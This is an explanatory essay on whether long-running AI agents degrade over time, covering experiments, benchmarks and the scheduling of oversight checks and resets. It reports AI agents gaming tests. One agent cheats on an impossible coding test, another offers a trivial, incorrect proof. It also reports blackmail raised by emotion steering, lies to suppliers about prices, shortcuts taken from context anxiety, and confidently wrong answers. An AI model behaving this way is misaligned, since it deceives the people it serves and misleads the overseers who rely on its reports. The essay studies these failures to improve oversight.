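Across all 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly, whereas fatigue should build up. Compaction, in which software replaces the older history with a summary, made almost no difference on average across 169 cases. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, produced a similar change. Coding text seems to have changed the models' tone regardless of how much work they had done.

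The size of the change is uncertain, because five scoring models disagreed even about the direction of the average change. It also varied among recent models in a September 2026 extension, where Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all. Also, preferring Python is not bad judgment. When models continued a real coding task, the task history in their context helped them choose the details of their next action, because it contained the relevant file names and error messages.

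Drift may also level off when it does grow. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested three open models on a rewriting task and in simulated customer-service conversations where the model played the customer. At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a standard for keeping to the user's goal. The gap between the two fluctuated around a roughly constant level. To estimate that level, they fitted a line:

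change in gap = a + b × current gap

If b is negative, large gaps tend to shrink and small ones tend to grow, so the gap should settle at −a/b, where the change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, this value was 20.4 without reminders of the goal and 17.6 with them.

A negative b can also come from random fluctuation. If the gap over six turns were 10, 14, 11, 15, 12 and 16, it would be rising by about half a point a turn. But the fitted line would still have a negative slope and put the stable level at about 13, because 14 and 15 are each followed by a lower value. The better evidence for levelling off is that the measured gaps stayed within a narrow range from early to late turns. But the rewriting task lasted only eight turns, so it can't show what happens over hours.

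Restating the goal usually helped the models, at least briefly, which suggests that the original instruction had lost some of its influence. In Mackworth's vigilance experiments, people's detection of signals also changed relatively little after the first hour, and a telephone call during the watch could restore it. Neither the levelling off nor the effect of reminders therefore clearly distinguishes models from people.

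### Five or six rejections and a questionnaire

Unlike the experiments above, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026) set out to make the work unpleasant. Each agent was told that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarise a technical document to strict criteria. Half the agents received clear feedback and quick acceptance. For the other half, a manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds, saying only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".

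The researchers varied three other things. Pay was either equal or unequal, with the inequality based on performance, a coin flip or favouritism towards a system run by humans. The manager was either respectful or curt. Half the agents were also told that workers who performed poorly might be "shut down and replaced". The researchers tested every combination in 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, each agent rated its agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

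Repeated rejection made agents more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and especially to agree that society needs radical restructuring. The average shift was 2% to 5% of the scale. It was largest for Sonnet (d = −0.6, where negative values mean less faith in the system). Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not. Neither pay nor the manager's manners had a large effect on any of the models.

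A shift of at most 5% of the scale can produce a Cohen's d of 0.6 if a model's answers to the questionnaire barely vary. On the 1-to-7 scale, 5% is 0.3 points, which is a d of 0.6 when the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5.

The experiment varied rejection rather than hours worked, although the title mentions overwork. Five or six revisions of a summary is a short session for an agent. The agents whose work was rejected also had more text in their contexts and less useful feedback than the others, and either could have affected their answers. A third group that made as many revisions, but got a clear reason each time, would help separate these causes.

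The main results also concern what agents said, not how well they worked. Imas and colleagues suggest that agents with such attitudes might shirk or sabotage tasks, and plan to study this. Until someone compares the quality of agents' work after rejection and after acceptance, the experiment is not evidence that tedious work impairs their judgment.

A smaller follow-up of 320 sessions tested whether the shift could survive a reset. The researchers asked each agent to write a short note for a future instance of itself that would be working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those given notes from agents whose work had been rejected expressed more critical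 attitudes than the others, although nobody had rejected their own work.

An agent that starts afresh can therefore pick up an attitude from its predecessor's notes, much as it can a wrong total. This influence may not last over many sessions, because agents also lose information as they pass it on.

### What repeated failure does inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for something like emotion in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions, which gave them a pattern for each emotion, called a vector. They could measure how strongly a vector was present, or artificially strengthen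 or weaken it, which is called steering.

In one experiment, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time limit. The Decoder reports that activation of the vector for "desperate" rose steadily as attempts failed. No honest solution could pass the test, and the model eventually used a trick that could.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The desperation signal was high while the model had no way forward and fell when it found one, even if that was cheating. When the model had to prove something unprovable, the signal rose during its genuine attempts and fell once it settled for a trivial version of the problem. Signals for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

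Of all these experiments, this one most resembles a person losing patience and taking the easy way out. Steering Sonnet 4.5 to strengthen its "desperate" signal made it cheat more, as did weakening "calm", which suggests that these signals help cause the behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that in a separate blackmail scenario, doing both raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. The blackmail test used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5.

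But the desperation signal differs from fatigue. It fell as soon as the model found a shortcut, without any rest, whereas a person who spends an afternoon on a failing program is still tired after finding a trick that makes it pass. These reports also don't show whether the signal rises during an equally long run of successes. If it doesn't, failure causes the rise, not the amount of work.

Researchers disagree about what the signal represents. Peiris argues that it may track a situation, such as having few options left, that human writers tend to describe in emotional language. One piece of evidence is that strengthening the "desperate" signal produced more cheating but no desperate-sounding text, while weakening the "calm" signal produced capital letters and outbursts. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object that human emotions also change attention, the speed of decisions and motivation,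 whereas they think the signals in Claude only influence what it writes.

Someone supervising an agent might still use such a signal as a warning, whatever it represents, but the signal may not cause the cheating it predicts. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an independent follow-up on a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, found that steering with emotion vectors changed the cheating rate by 40 percentage points on the main scenario. Suppressing the signal that predicted cheating did not lower the rate.

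### Three explanations for tired-sounding agents

The agents in the rejection experiment may have been imitating human workers, whose complaints about pointless work and bad managers appear in the training text. Developers then train models to play an assistant. However, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that developers never fully define this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. Sofroniew and colleagues expect models to learn a concept of fatigue too, although they find that assistants express such bodily states less often than emotions.

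The vocabulary fits this explanation, since "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most distinguished the writing of rejected agents from that of the others. The small effect of unfair pay and a rude manager is harder to explain, because people complain about those too. One possible reason is that the agents learned about pay in a single announcement, while the rejections continued over several rounds of the conversation.

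There is little evidence for the alternative, that failure builds up a lasting internal state in the model, as work does in a tired person. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent neural activity that encoded an emotional state for the assistant. The emotion vectors mostly reflected the passage the model was reading or about to write. A history of failure can still affect the model, but through the text in its context.

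The agents may also have responded to the experimenters' cues. A curt manager, unexplained rejections and a questionnaire about labour unions made it fairly easy to guess what the researchers hoped to find. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models' writing showed awareness of being in a study. But if the models were only giving the expected answers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro should have become more favourable to unions, and unfair pay should have had an effect too.

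Two changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Software returns the work, with no manager or co-workers | Researchers score a later task and ask for no opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human workers | The shift in attitudes shrinks | Work may get worse, as a resentful worker's might |
| A state that builds up with failure | The shift remains | Work changes |
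| Responding to cues | The shift shrinks | Work stays the same |

So far, imitation explains more of the results than any other account. It fits the agents' vocabulary and the effect of the notes, and the trading experiments show separately that models continue what they find in their context, even when another model wrote it. The behaviour can still do harm if it is imitation, because an agent continuing a story about a fed-up worker may cut corners on its actual task.

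### Hurrying when the context seems nearly full

In September 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was near the end of its context window, a behavior Cognition called "context anxiety". The model often did this with plenty of room left, because it underestimated how much remained. It worked normally when Cognition enabled a window of a million tokens but used only 200,000 of them.

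The model's hurrying was more like a response to a deadline than like fatigue, though the two look similar from the outside, since Cognition's workaround changed the model's estimate of how much room it had without giving it a rest or shortening its history.

Newer models may not do this. Anthropic's engineers later reported that the habit had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after Sonnet 4.5, and that they no longer needed to reset the agent to prevent it. Developers could check a current model by copying a half-finished session several times and telling each copy that a different amount of context remains. If the copies told that little context remains stop sooner or test their work less, the model still has the habit.

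## Simulations and logs of agents that run for days

Most experiments on agents' goals and attitudes end after a few dozen rounds. To see what happens over thousands, researchers have had agents run simulated businesses, play a video game and, more recently, run real shops. These tests are closer to the way companies hope to use agents, but a failure late in a run can have many causes.

### Running a vending machine

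*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had nine models manage a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find wholesalers, order snacks and drinks by email, wait a few days for delivery, stock the machine and set prices. A formula calculated sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. These tasks are simple and change little from month to month, so a decline in performance would be hard to attribute to more difficult work.

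A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten hours of real time. The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up later.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844. But in its worst run Sonnet sold nothing, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

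Most of the collapses began when the agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived. An email gave the expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the goods on the morning of that date, but they sometimes arrived later in the day, so the attempt produced an error. Waiting would have solved the problem. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead declared a system failure, announced that it was closing the business, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages writing its commands as ordinary text, which the software could not carry out.

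Some of these failures came too early for the length of the run to explain them, though the transcripts read as if a person had cracked under pressure. An agent can misread a delivery date on its first order. Sonnet's shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days, and four of the five runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days.

Once a run had gone wrong, the agent's own messages about failure made up much of the text it received next. This may have kept it on the same course, as wrong totals did in the running-total experiments, although Backlund and Petersson did not test this by editing the history. One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover after declaring its business dead at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email had arrived after its attempt to restock, and it began selling again. It had no pause or reset, so rest does not explain the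 recovery.

Agents also used their tools less as the simulation went on, which looks like falling effort. For the two best models, Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline to runs ending at different times, which left fewer runs in the later averages. But o3-mini spent long periods doing little except waiting for the next day.

### Whether the agents ran out of memory

One possible cause is context-length degradation, since the text each model received grew until it reached the 30,000-token limit. Backlund and Petersson checked whether sales stopped at about the time the memory filled up:

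| Model | Average days until memory was full | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot be the sole explanation.

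The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation does little to support it. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to 0.81, but even that would not show that a full memory causes collapse. A model that takes many actions a day fills its memory and uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer simulated days, so the two numbers would tend to rise and fall together anyway.

Sonnet's results are more informative. Its context reached its maximum length after 51 days on average, yet the agent kept selling for another 51 days. Longer input may still do some harm, because GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Forgetting may also matter, because the software dropped old messages once the memory was full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after that point.

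### The vending machines of 2026

Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, made the successor, *Vending-Bench 2*. It simulates a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

GPT-6 Astra has the highest average on Vending-Bench, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. These amounts aren't comparable with the 2025 results because the runs are longer and the rules have changed.

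According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with "no signs of performance degradation". This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent can work through thousands of messages without its performance declining. However, it covers only the top-ranked models, and an agent can keep using its tools at a steady rate while making worse decisions.

Such a decline might not show in the bank balance. An agent that has made money can place larger orders, so its profits may grow even as its judgment gets worse. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, notes that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why agents succeed or fail.

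An agent can also work steadily but badly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. An agent could fall that far short by bargaining badly from the first day to the last.

Some recent models also score low for reasons unrelated to the length of the run. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th. According to Andon Labs, as reported in Chinese by 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognised the test, suspected that its suppliers and customers were traps, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7. In a conference talk also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) links this to Anthropic's removal of some training in business skills.

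Misconduct late in a run also does not necessarily mean that the model has become less honest over time. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 understated to a new supplier what its previous distributor had charged, multiplying the real prices by about 0.79. In another run, it gave a supplier false prices on day 6. Andon Labs does not attribute the lies to the length of the runs.

Five runs are too few to rule out rare collapses. A model that collapses in 10% of its runs would get through five without a collapse 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one that collapses in 45% of its runs would still do so 5% of the time.

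### Hundreds of hours of Pokémon

Google's June 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models described a much longer run of a single agent. An independent developer had connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the video game *Pokémon Blue*, in which the player explores a map, trains creatures and fights battles. The agent took about 813 hours to finish the game the first time.

Google's researchers reported that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model could accept more than a million tokens, so it had not reached its limit. The researchers themselves linked the problem to the length of the context, but they did not compare the agent with a copy that faced the same part of the game with a shorter history. An agent that was stuck on part of the game would also build up a long history and repeat its actions.

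The report also describes episodes of "panic." When the agent's creatures were close to defeat, the agent repeatedly reasoned that it needed to heal them or escape. Its reasoning seemed to get worse at these times, and for stretches the agent stopped using a route-finding tool it had relied on before.

This panic depended on danger in the game, which could arise in the second hour as easily as in the 700th. It is closer to the "desperate" signal that rose in Claude as its attempts failed than to fatigue. The observations come from one model playing one game, and the developer was still changing the software during the first run. They suggest hypotheses to test, but they don't show how common the behaviour is.

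### How a summary loses a constraint

An agent that works for days soon produces more text than its context window can hold. The original Vending-Bench dropped the oldest text. Many coding agents use compaction instead.

In a typical version, the software counts the tokens in the context. When the total nears the limit, it prompts the model to summarise the task, the decisions so far and the remaining work. It then builds a new context from the standing instructions, the summary and perhaps the last few messages, and the agent continues from there. The next compaction summarises text that begins with this summary.

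Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a program that exports invoices, and says that dates must stay in day-month-year order because the accountants' software can't read anything else. The agent's first summary of its work includes "keep the date format". Forty files later, its second summary lists the parts that now run faster and the tests that pass, but leaves out the date format because none of the recent work involved it. The agent then tidies up the program by changing the dates to the more standard year-month-day order. The accountants can no longer open the exported file, even though every test passes.

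Repeated compaction makes such a loss more likely. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has a 59% chance of surviving five compactions and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

The agent lost the instruction at one moment, when the second summary replaced the first, though the user might think it had become careless after a long day. A new agent given the same summary could make the same mistake in its first minute. The original agent would probably avoid the mistake if the user repeated the sentence about dates. Saving the instruction in a file that the software adds to every new context would protect it from compaction.

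Ding and colleagues found that compaction had almost no effect on the shift in models' tone during coding sessions. This is weak evidence that compaction preserves instructions, because tone runs through all of a session's text, while a constraint may appear in a single sentence.

### Agents whose memories age

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured how well agents remember facts across many separate sessions. They generated conversations in advance containing facts such as a budget or a project decision, then fed them to ten memory systems paired with six models. They did more than 400 runs, each lasting 50 to 200 sessions. At intervals, they asked the agent about the facts without letting the questions change its memory, and scored the answers against a key.

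Zhu and colleagues call the decline ageing and divide it into four kinds:

- **Compression:** the system drops details when it writes or rewrites its memory, because it can't know what someone will ask later. Compaction carries the same risk.
- **Interference:** the right fact is still in the memory, but similar facts crowd it out. An assistant with many clients may find the wrong client's budget.
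- **Revision:** a fact changes and the agent gives the old value. For example, it keeps planning meals around a diet that the user has given up.
- **Maintenance:** an operator changes the system, for instance by replacing the model, and the agent loses facts it had kept until then.

The researchers measured each kind separately. The table shows results after 50 sessions for four of the memory systems, first with GPT-4o mini and then with the much newer GPT-6 Luna:

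| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the complete record | 0% → 0% | 37 → 37 points | 57% → 54% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 76% → 9% | 17 → 3 points | 50% → 6% |
| Running summary | 88% → 56% | 15 → 21 points | 56% → 13% |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory | 88% → 97% | 16 → 17 points | 19% → 4% |

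The newer model helped a great deal when it managed its own notes, but it barely helped the system that searches the complete record. In that system, a search index chooses which passages the model receives, and even a better model can't use the passages the index leaves out. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model fixes problems only in the stages it carries out.

With the consolidated memory, the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. The researchers also replaced the model after 30 sessions and compared the result with a run that kept the original. The replacement hardly affected systems based on search. In most systems where the model rewrote the memory, performance moved towards the new model's level. In the worst case, switching between the two Haiku versions raised the share of lost facts by 64 percentage points.

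To find out which stage needs repair, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions. The agent first used its own memory as usual, with accuracy A₁. It then received the relevant items from its memory, as if its search were perfect (A₂). Finally, it received the relevant passages from the original conversations (A₃). The differences divide the errors among the stages:

search error = A₂ − A₁

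writing error = A₃ − A₂

error in using the information = 1 − A₃

Suppose the three accuracies are 50%, 80% and 95%. Poor search accounts for 30 percentage points of error, poor notes for 15, and mistakes in using the right information for 5, so improving the search would help most. The method identifies the likely main source of error, but the stages can interact, so Zhu and colleagues don't treat the division as exact.

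Agents often failed to work out how many times a value had changed or what it had been before, even when they could see the full history, and no repair in the study solved this problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing this information explicitly as each change comes in. They did not test this, but Şenol's experiment supports it, since models answered far more questions correctly when a separate program calculated the current state for them.

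These failures are hard to notice. As similar facts piled up, GPT-4o mini rarely said that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else. The instructions asked for only a value, which discouraged it from admitting that it didn't know. But in another test, agents did tasks that depended on a stored fact, such as writing an email to "my gym". They did worse than on direct questions, and most of their wrong replies still looked complete, while only a minority asked the user for the missing information. Someone who checked only whether the replies were fluent and on topic would have missed most of the decline.

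This ageing does not resemble tiredness. Zhu and colleagues wrote the conversations beforehand, so the agents only had to store them. A reset wouldn't help, because the model would still read the same damaged memory.

### How long people let agents work

Runs of several days are still far from typical. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous October, and have probably grown since.

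These figures measure how long the agent worked before it stopped or the user stepped in. A session can include many turns, so its context may have built up over much longer than 45 minutes.

New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users also let it act without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they stop checking every action and watch the agent, stepping in when needed. The interruption rate therefore depends on the user's habits as well as the agent's mistakes, so a rise during a session wouldn't by itself show that the agent was getting worse.

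Counting errors directly would be better, but real sessions vary in length. Suppose that half of all sessions are easy and end after 20 steps, while the other half are hard and last 100 steps. The error rate stays at 1% throughout the easy sessions and 5% throughout the hard ones. In the first 20 steps, the average error rate is 3%. After that only the hard sessions remain, so the average rises to 5%, although no agent has got worse. In METR's data, a mix of easy and hard tasks could have the opposite effect and hide a real decline.

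Comparing early and late steps only within the 100-step sessions would remove this problem, but not the problem that the later steps of a task are often harder. An agent asked to fix a list of faults may start with the simple ones and spend its last hours on one it has already failed to fix three times.

### Agents in charge of real businesses

Andon Labs has also let agents run real businesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed a café in Stockholm from March 2026 and lost about $6,000 before fixed costs, with a steep drop in mid-April. The company then put GPT-5.5 in charge, and results improved slightly.

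The new manager was a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting fresh. Petersson also cautions that conditions had changed, since Gemini had run the café during the publicity around its opening. Andon Labs blamed the losses on over-ordering and on how easily people could fool the agent. In one exchange, a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, and the agent explained how to get the barista to apply it.

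A newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has agents invent and run their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first 15 businesses all lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. Total losses can't show whether the agents' decisions got worse over the 77 hours, and a business with no sales may have been a poor idea from the start.

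The incidents that people hear about are also a biased sample, because an agent's message to the FBI about a vending machine gets more attention than 300 days of restocking soft drinks. An agent may also do something striking once by chance. In June, a Gemini agent running one of Andon Labs' radio stations played a listener's request for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. Andon Labs later replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

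Petersson wants to use such replays because models often recognise simulations, while events in a real business happen only once. The same method could test whether long service affects decisions. Researchers could give some copies the station's full broadcasting history and others only the request and the standing instructions. If the copies with the full history played the song more often, something in that history would have affected the decision.

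## Whether to time oversight around drift

Someone supervising a long-running agent can schedule checks of its work, which find mistakes but don't change the agent, and resets, which only give it a fresh context. A reset helps only if a fresh agent would do better than the current one, but checks can be useful even if the agent never gets worse, because a steady error rate still produces errors.

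### When a reset helps

Engineers face a similar choice with machine parts. They can run a pump until it breaks, or replace it at a fixed age while it still works. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan analysed the second policy in 1965. Early replacement reduces failures if the pump's hazard rate, the rate at which working pumps fail, rises with age. If the hazard rate is constant, an old pump that still works is as good as a new one, so replacing it doesn't reduce failures. If the hazard rate falls with age, replacement increases failures, because a new pump is more likely to fail than one that has already been running for a while.

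Izadi and Fathimanesh (2018), in *Testing Exponentiality Against a Trend Change in Mean Time to Failure*, give the formula for the average time until a part fails in service, when engineers replace every part that reaches age t:

M(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(x) dx / (1 − S(t))

S(x) is the chance that a part lasts beyond age x. The top of the fraction is the average time each part spends in use, and the bottom is the chance that it fails before its replacement is due. With a constant hazard λ, S(x) is e^(−λx) and the top is (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. M(t) is then 1/λ for every t, so the replacement schedule makes no difference.

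The table shows this reasoning applied to four agents with invented risks. Each works for eight hours, and one failure ruins the job. A reset has no drawbacks and returns the risk to its first-hour value. The percentages are each agent's chances of finishing.

| Risk of failing in each hour | No reset | One reset, after four hours | Reset every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for four hours, then 15% | 43% | 66% | 66% |
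| 10% throughout | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 15% for four hours, then 5% | 43% | 27% | 27% |
| 15% in the first hour, 2% in the next three, then 20% | 33% | 64% | 27% |

The first three agents finish equally often without resets, so you couldn't tell from their success rates on eight-hour jobs which of them to reset. The fourth might misunderstand some tasks at the start and get worse again once its context fills up. One reset nearly doubles its chances of finishing, but hourly resets make it repeat its first hour, which is its riskiest. Izadi and Fathimanesh designed their test to detect lifetimes like the fourth agent's, for which M(t) rises to a peak and then falls.

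Replacement reduces failures even without a steadily rising hazard, as long as a new part tends to outlast a used one of any age. Marshall and Proschan (1972) studied this condition, among others, in *Classes of distributions applicable in replacement with renewal theory implications*.

It isn't clear which row describes real agents, because METR's task results showed a falling hazard under one method and a rising hazard under another. Giving a fresh agent a copy of the half-finished work would test more directly whether a reset helps.

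### What a reset removes

Resetting an agent renews less than replacing a pump does, because the agent still works on the same files and usually reads notes it wrote earlier. The reset removes wrong totals and failed attempts that the model might otherwise imitate, but it can also remove text the agent needs, as shortening the history probably did in Mittal's experiments.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that ran for tens of hours. After a few hours it became less active and often fell into idle loops, even though its software used compaction to shorten the history. The researchers found that resetting it every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files.

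This is what a rising hazard would look like. In the basic set-up, however, the agent had no assignment, and whenever it stopped, an automatic message told it to keep doing whatever it wanted. An agent with no task may go idle for reasons that don't apply to one repairing a program. The researchers expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents improve.

The agent can also choose when to clear its history. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), it does this by calling a tool that keeps only the user's task, the agent's saved notes and a record of its progress. The new context includes instructions to trust the notes and not to repeat completed work. These instructions save time if the notes are right, but they also discourage the agent from checking the notes for errors.

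Notes cannot repair a program that the agent has partly broken. *AgentRewind* (2026) introduces a system that returns both the agent's context and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint, and reports higher success on long tasks. This undoes a bad edit and removes it from the agent's context, but it could not reverse actions that reach outside the environment, such as sending an email.

A restart looks most attractive after a failed attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) compares an agent that keeps its failed attempts in context with one that starts clean each time. Suppose a clean attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and an attempt that follows a failure in the same context succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chances of at least one success in K attempts are:

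clean restarts: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K

same context: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

For a benchmark of software repairs, the paper sets the probability of success at 0.761 for a clean attempt (p₀) and 0.113 for a retry without a clean restart (p₁). With three attempts, the formulas give success rates of 98.6% with clean restarts and 81.2% without them, so clean restarts would complete 21% more tasks in relative terms.

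The calculated 21% is probably too high because it assumes that an agent starting fresh on a task it has just failed has the same 76% chance of success as on a first attempt at any task. Failed tasks are likely to be harder than average, and repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually had the same result. If an agent could always do 76% of the tasks and never the rest, clean restarts would not help. Restarting also requires a check to detect that an attempt has failed.

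### How often to check

Suppose that each check costs c, that mistakes arrive at a steady rate of λ an hour, and that every hour a mistake goes undetected costs L. Someone who checks every T hours spends c/T an hour on checking. A mistake is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so it goes undetected for T/2 hours on average:

hourly cost = c/T + λLT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The cost is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λL/2, is zero:

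T = √(2c/(λL))

If a check takes five minutes, the agent makes one mistake every 20 hours, and each hour that a mistake goes undetected adds an hour of rework, then the best interval between checks, T, is √(2 × 1/12 × 20), or about 1.8 hours. If drift doubles the error rate, T falls only to about 1.3 hours, because the rate is inside the square root.

| Situation | Interval between checks | Cost per hour of the agent's work |
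|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.8 hours | 5.5 minutes |
| Error rate doubles, supervisor adjusts | 1.3 hours | 7.7 minutes |
| Error rate doubles, supervisor doesn't adjust | 1.8 hours | 8.2 minutes |
| Each check takes one minute | 0.8 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| Each check catches half the mistakes | 1.1 hours | 9.5 minutes |

A supervisor who ignored the doubling would lose about half a minute for each hour the agent worked. In general, checking at r times the best interval multiplies the total time lost by (r + 1/r)/2, so doubling the interval increases it by only 25%. In this example, making checks quicker or more thorough matters much more than adjusting their timing.

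It would also take many sessions to find out whether the rate had doubled. At one mistake every 20 hours, the first halves of 100 eight-hour sessions would contain about 20 mistakes. If the rate doubled halfway through, the second halves would contain about 40. A team with only ten sessions would expect two early mistakes and four late ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The last row of the table needs a modified formula. If each check catches a mistake with probability q, then on average the mistake survives 1/q − 1 intervals after the first check and goes undetected for T(1/q − 1/2) hours in total. This assumes the checks are independent, which is optimistic because a mistake that looked right at one check will probably look right at the next.

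In 1974 John Young derived the same square-root formula for computers that might crash. A long computation can save its state at intervals, so that a crash destroys only the work done since the last save, or checkpoint. Young's best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × time to save × average time between crashes), which matches the formula above when each hour a mistake goes undetected adds an hour of rework. Operators notice a crash at once, but an agent's mistake can stay hidden until someone looks.

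The formula assumes that the loss grows steadily with time. If later work builds on the mistake, the loss may grow with the square of the time. The best interval between checks then varies with the inverse cube root of the error rate, so doubling the rate shortens the interval by only 21%. The formula is no use for irreversible actions. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, the damage is complete immediately, and a check five minutes later is no better than one two hours later.

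### Planned checks with real people

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested planned checks on shorter tasks. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When people saw that a final result was wrong, they usually inspected the steps in order from the beginning until they found the first error.

The researchers then wrote a program that calculates where to place checks from the chance that each step is right and the time people need to confirm a result, find an error and wait for the agent to redo the work. In one example, five steps had chances of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of being right. Once the user had verified the first step, the program scheduled checks after the second, third and fifth, so checks were closer together where the agent was less reliable.

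In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game in 8 to 16 steps. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with planned checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider.

The program assumed the agent was equally accurate at every step of a task, so these savings did not depend on the agent getting worse. Planned checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its error early and by about 2% when it made it in the middle. They added 4.5% for late errors, which the final check would soon have caught anyway. In short tasks like these, a drifting agent would make more late errors, the kind for which planned checks added time.

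### Checks triggered by events

An agent may take ten actions in an hour or a thousand, so elapsed time is a poor guide to how much could have gone wrong. Software can call a person when the agent shows signs of trouble, rather than at set intervals. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes habits that are easy to count, such as rereading files and repeating failed commands. The review also covers tests of web agents that succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short versions of a task but less than 10% of the time when it came inside a long history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. A program can detect loops in a log without judging the quality of the work.

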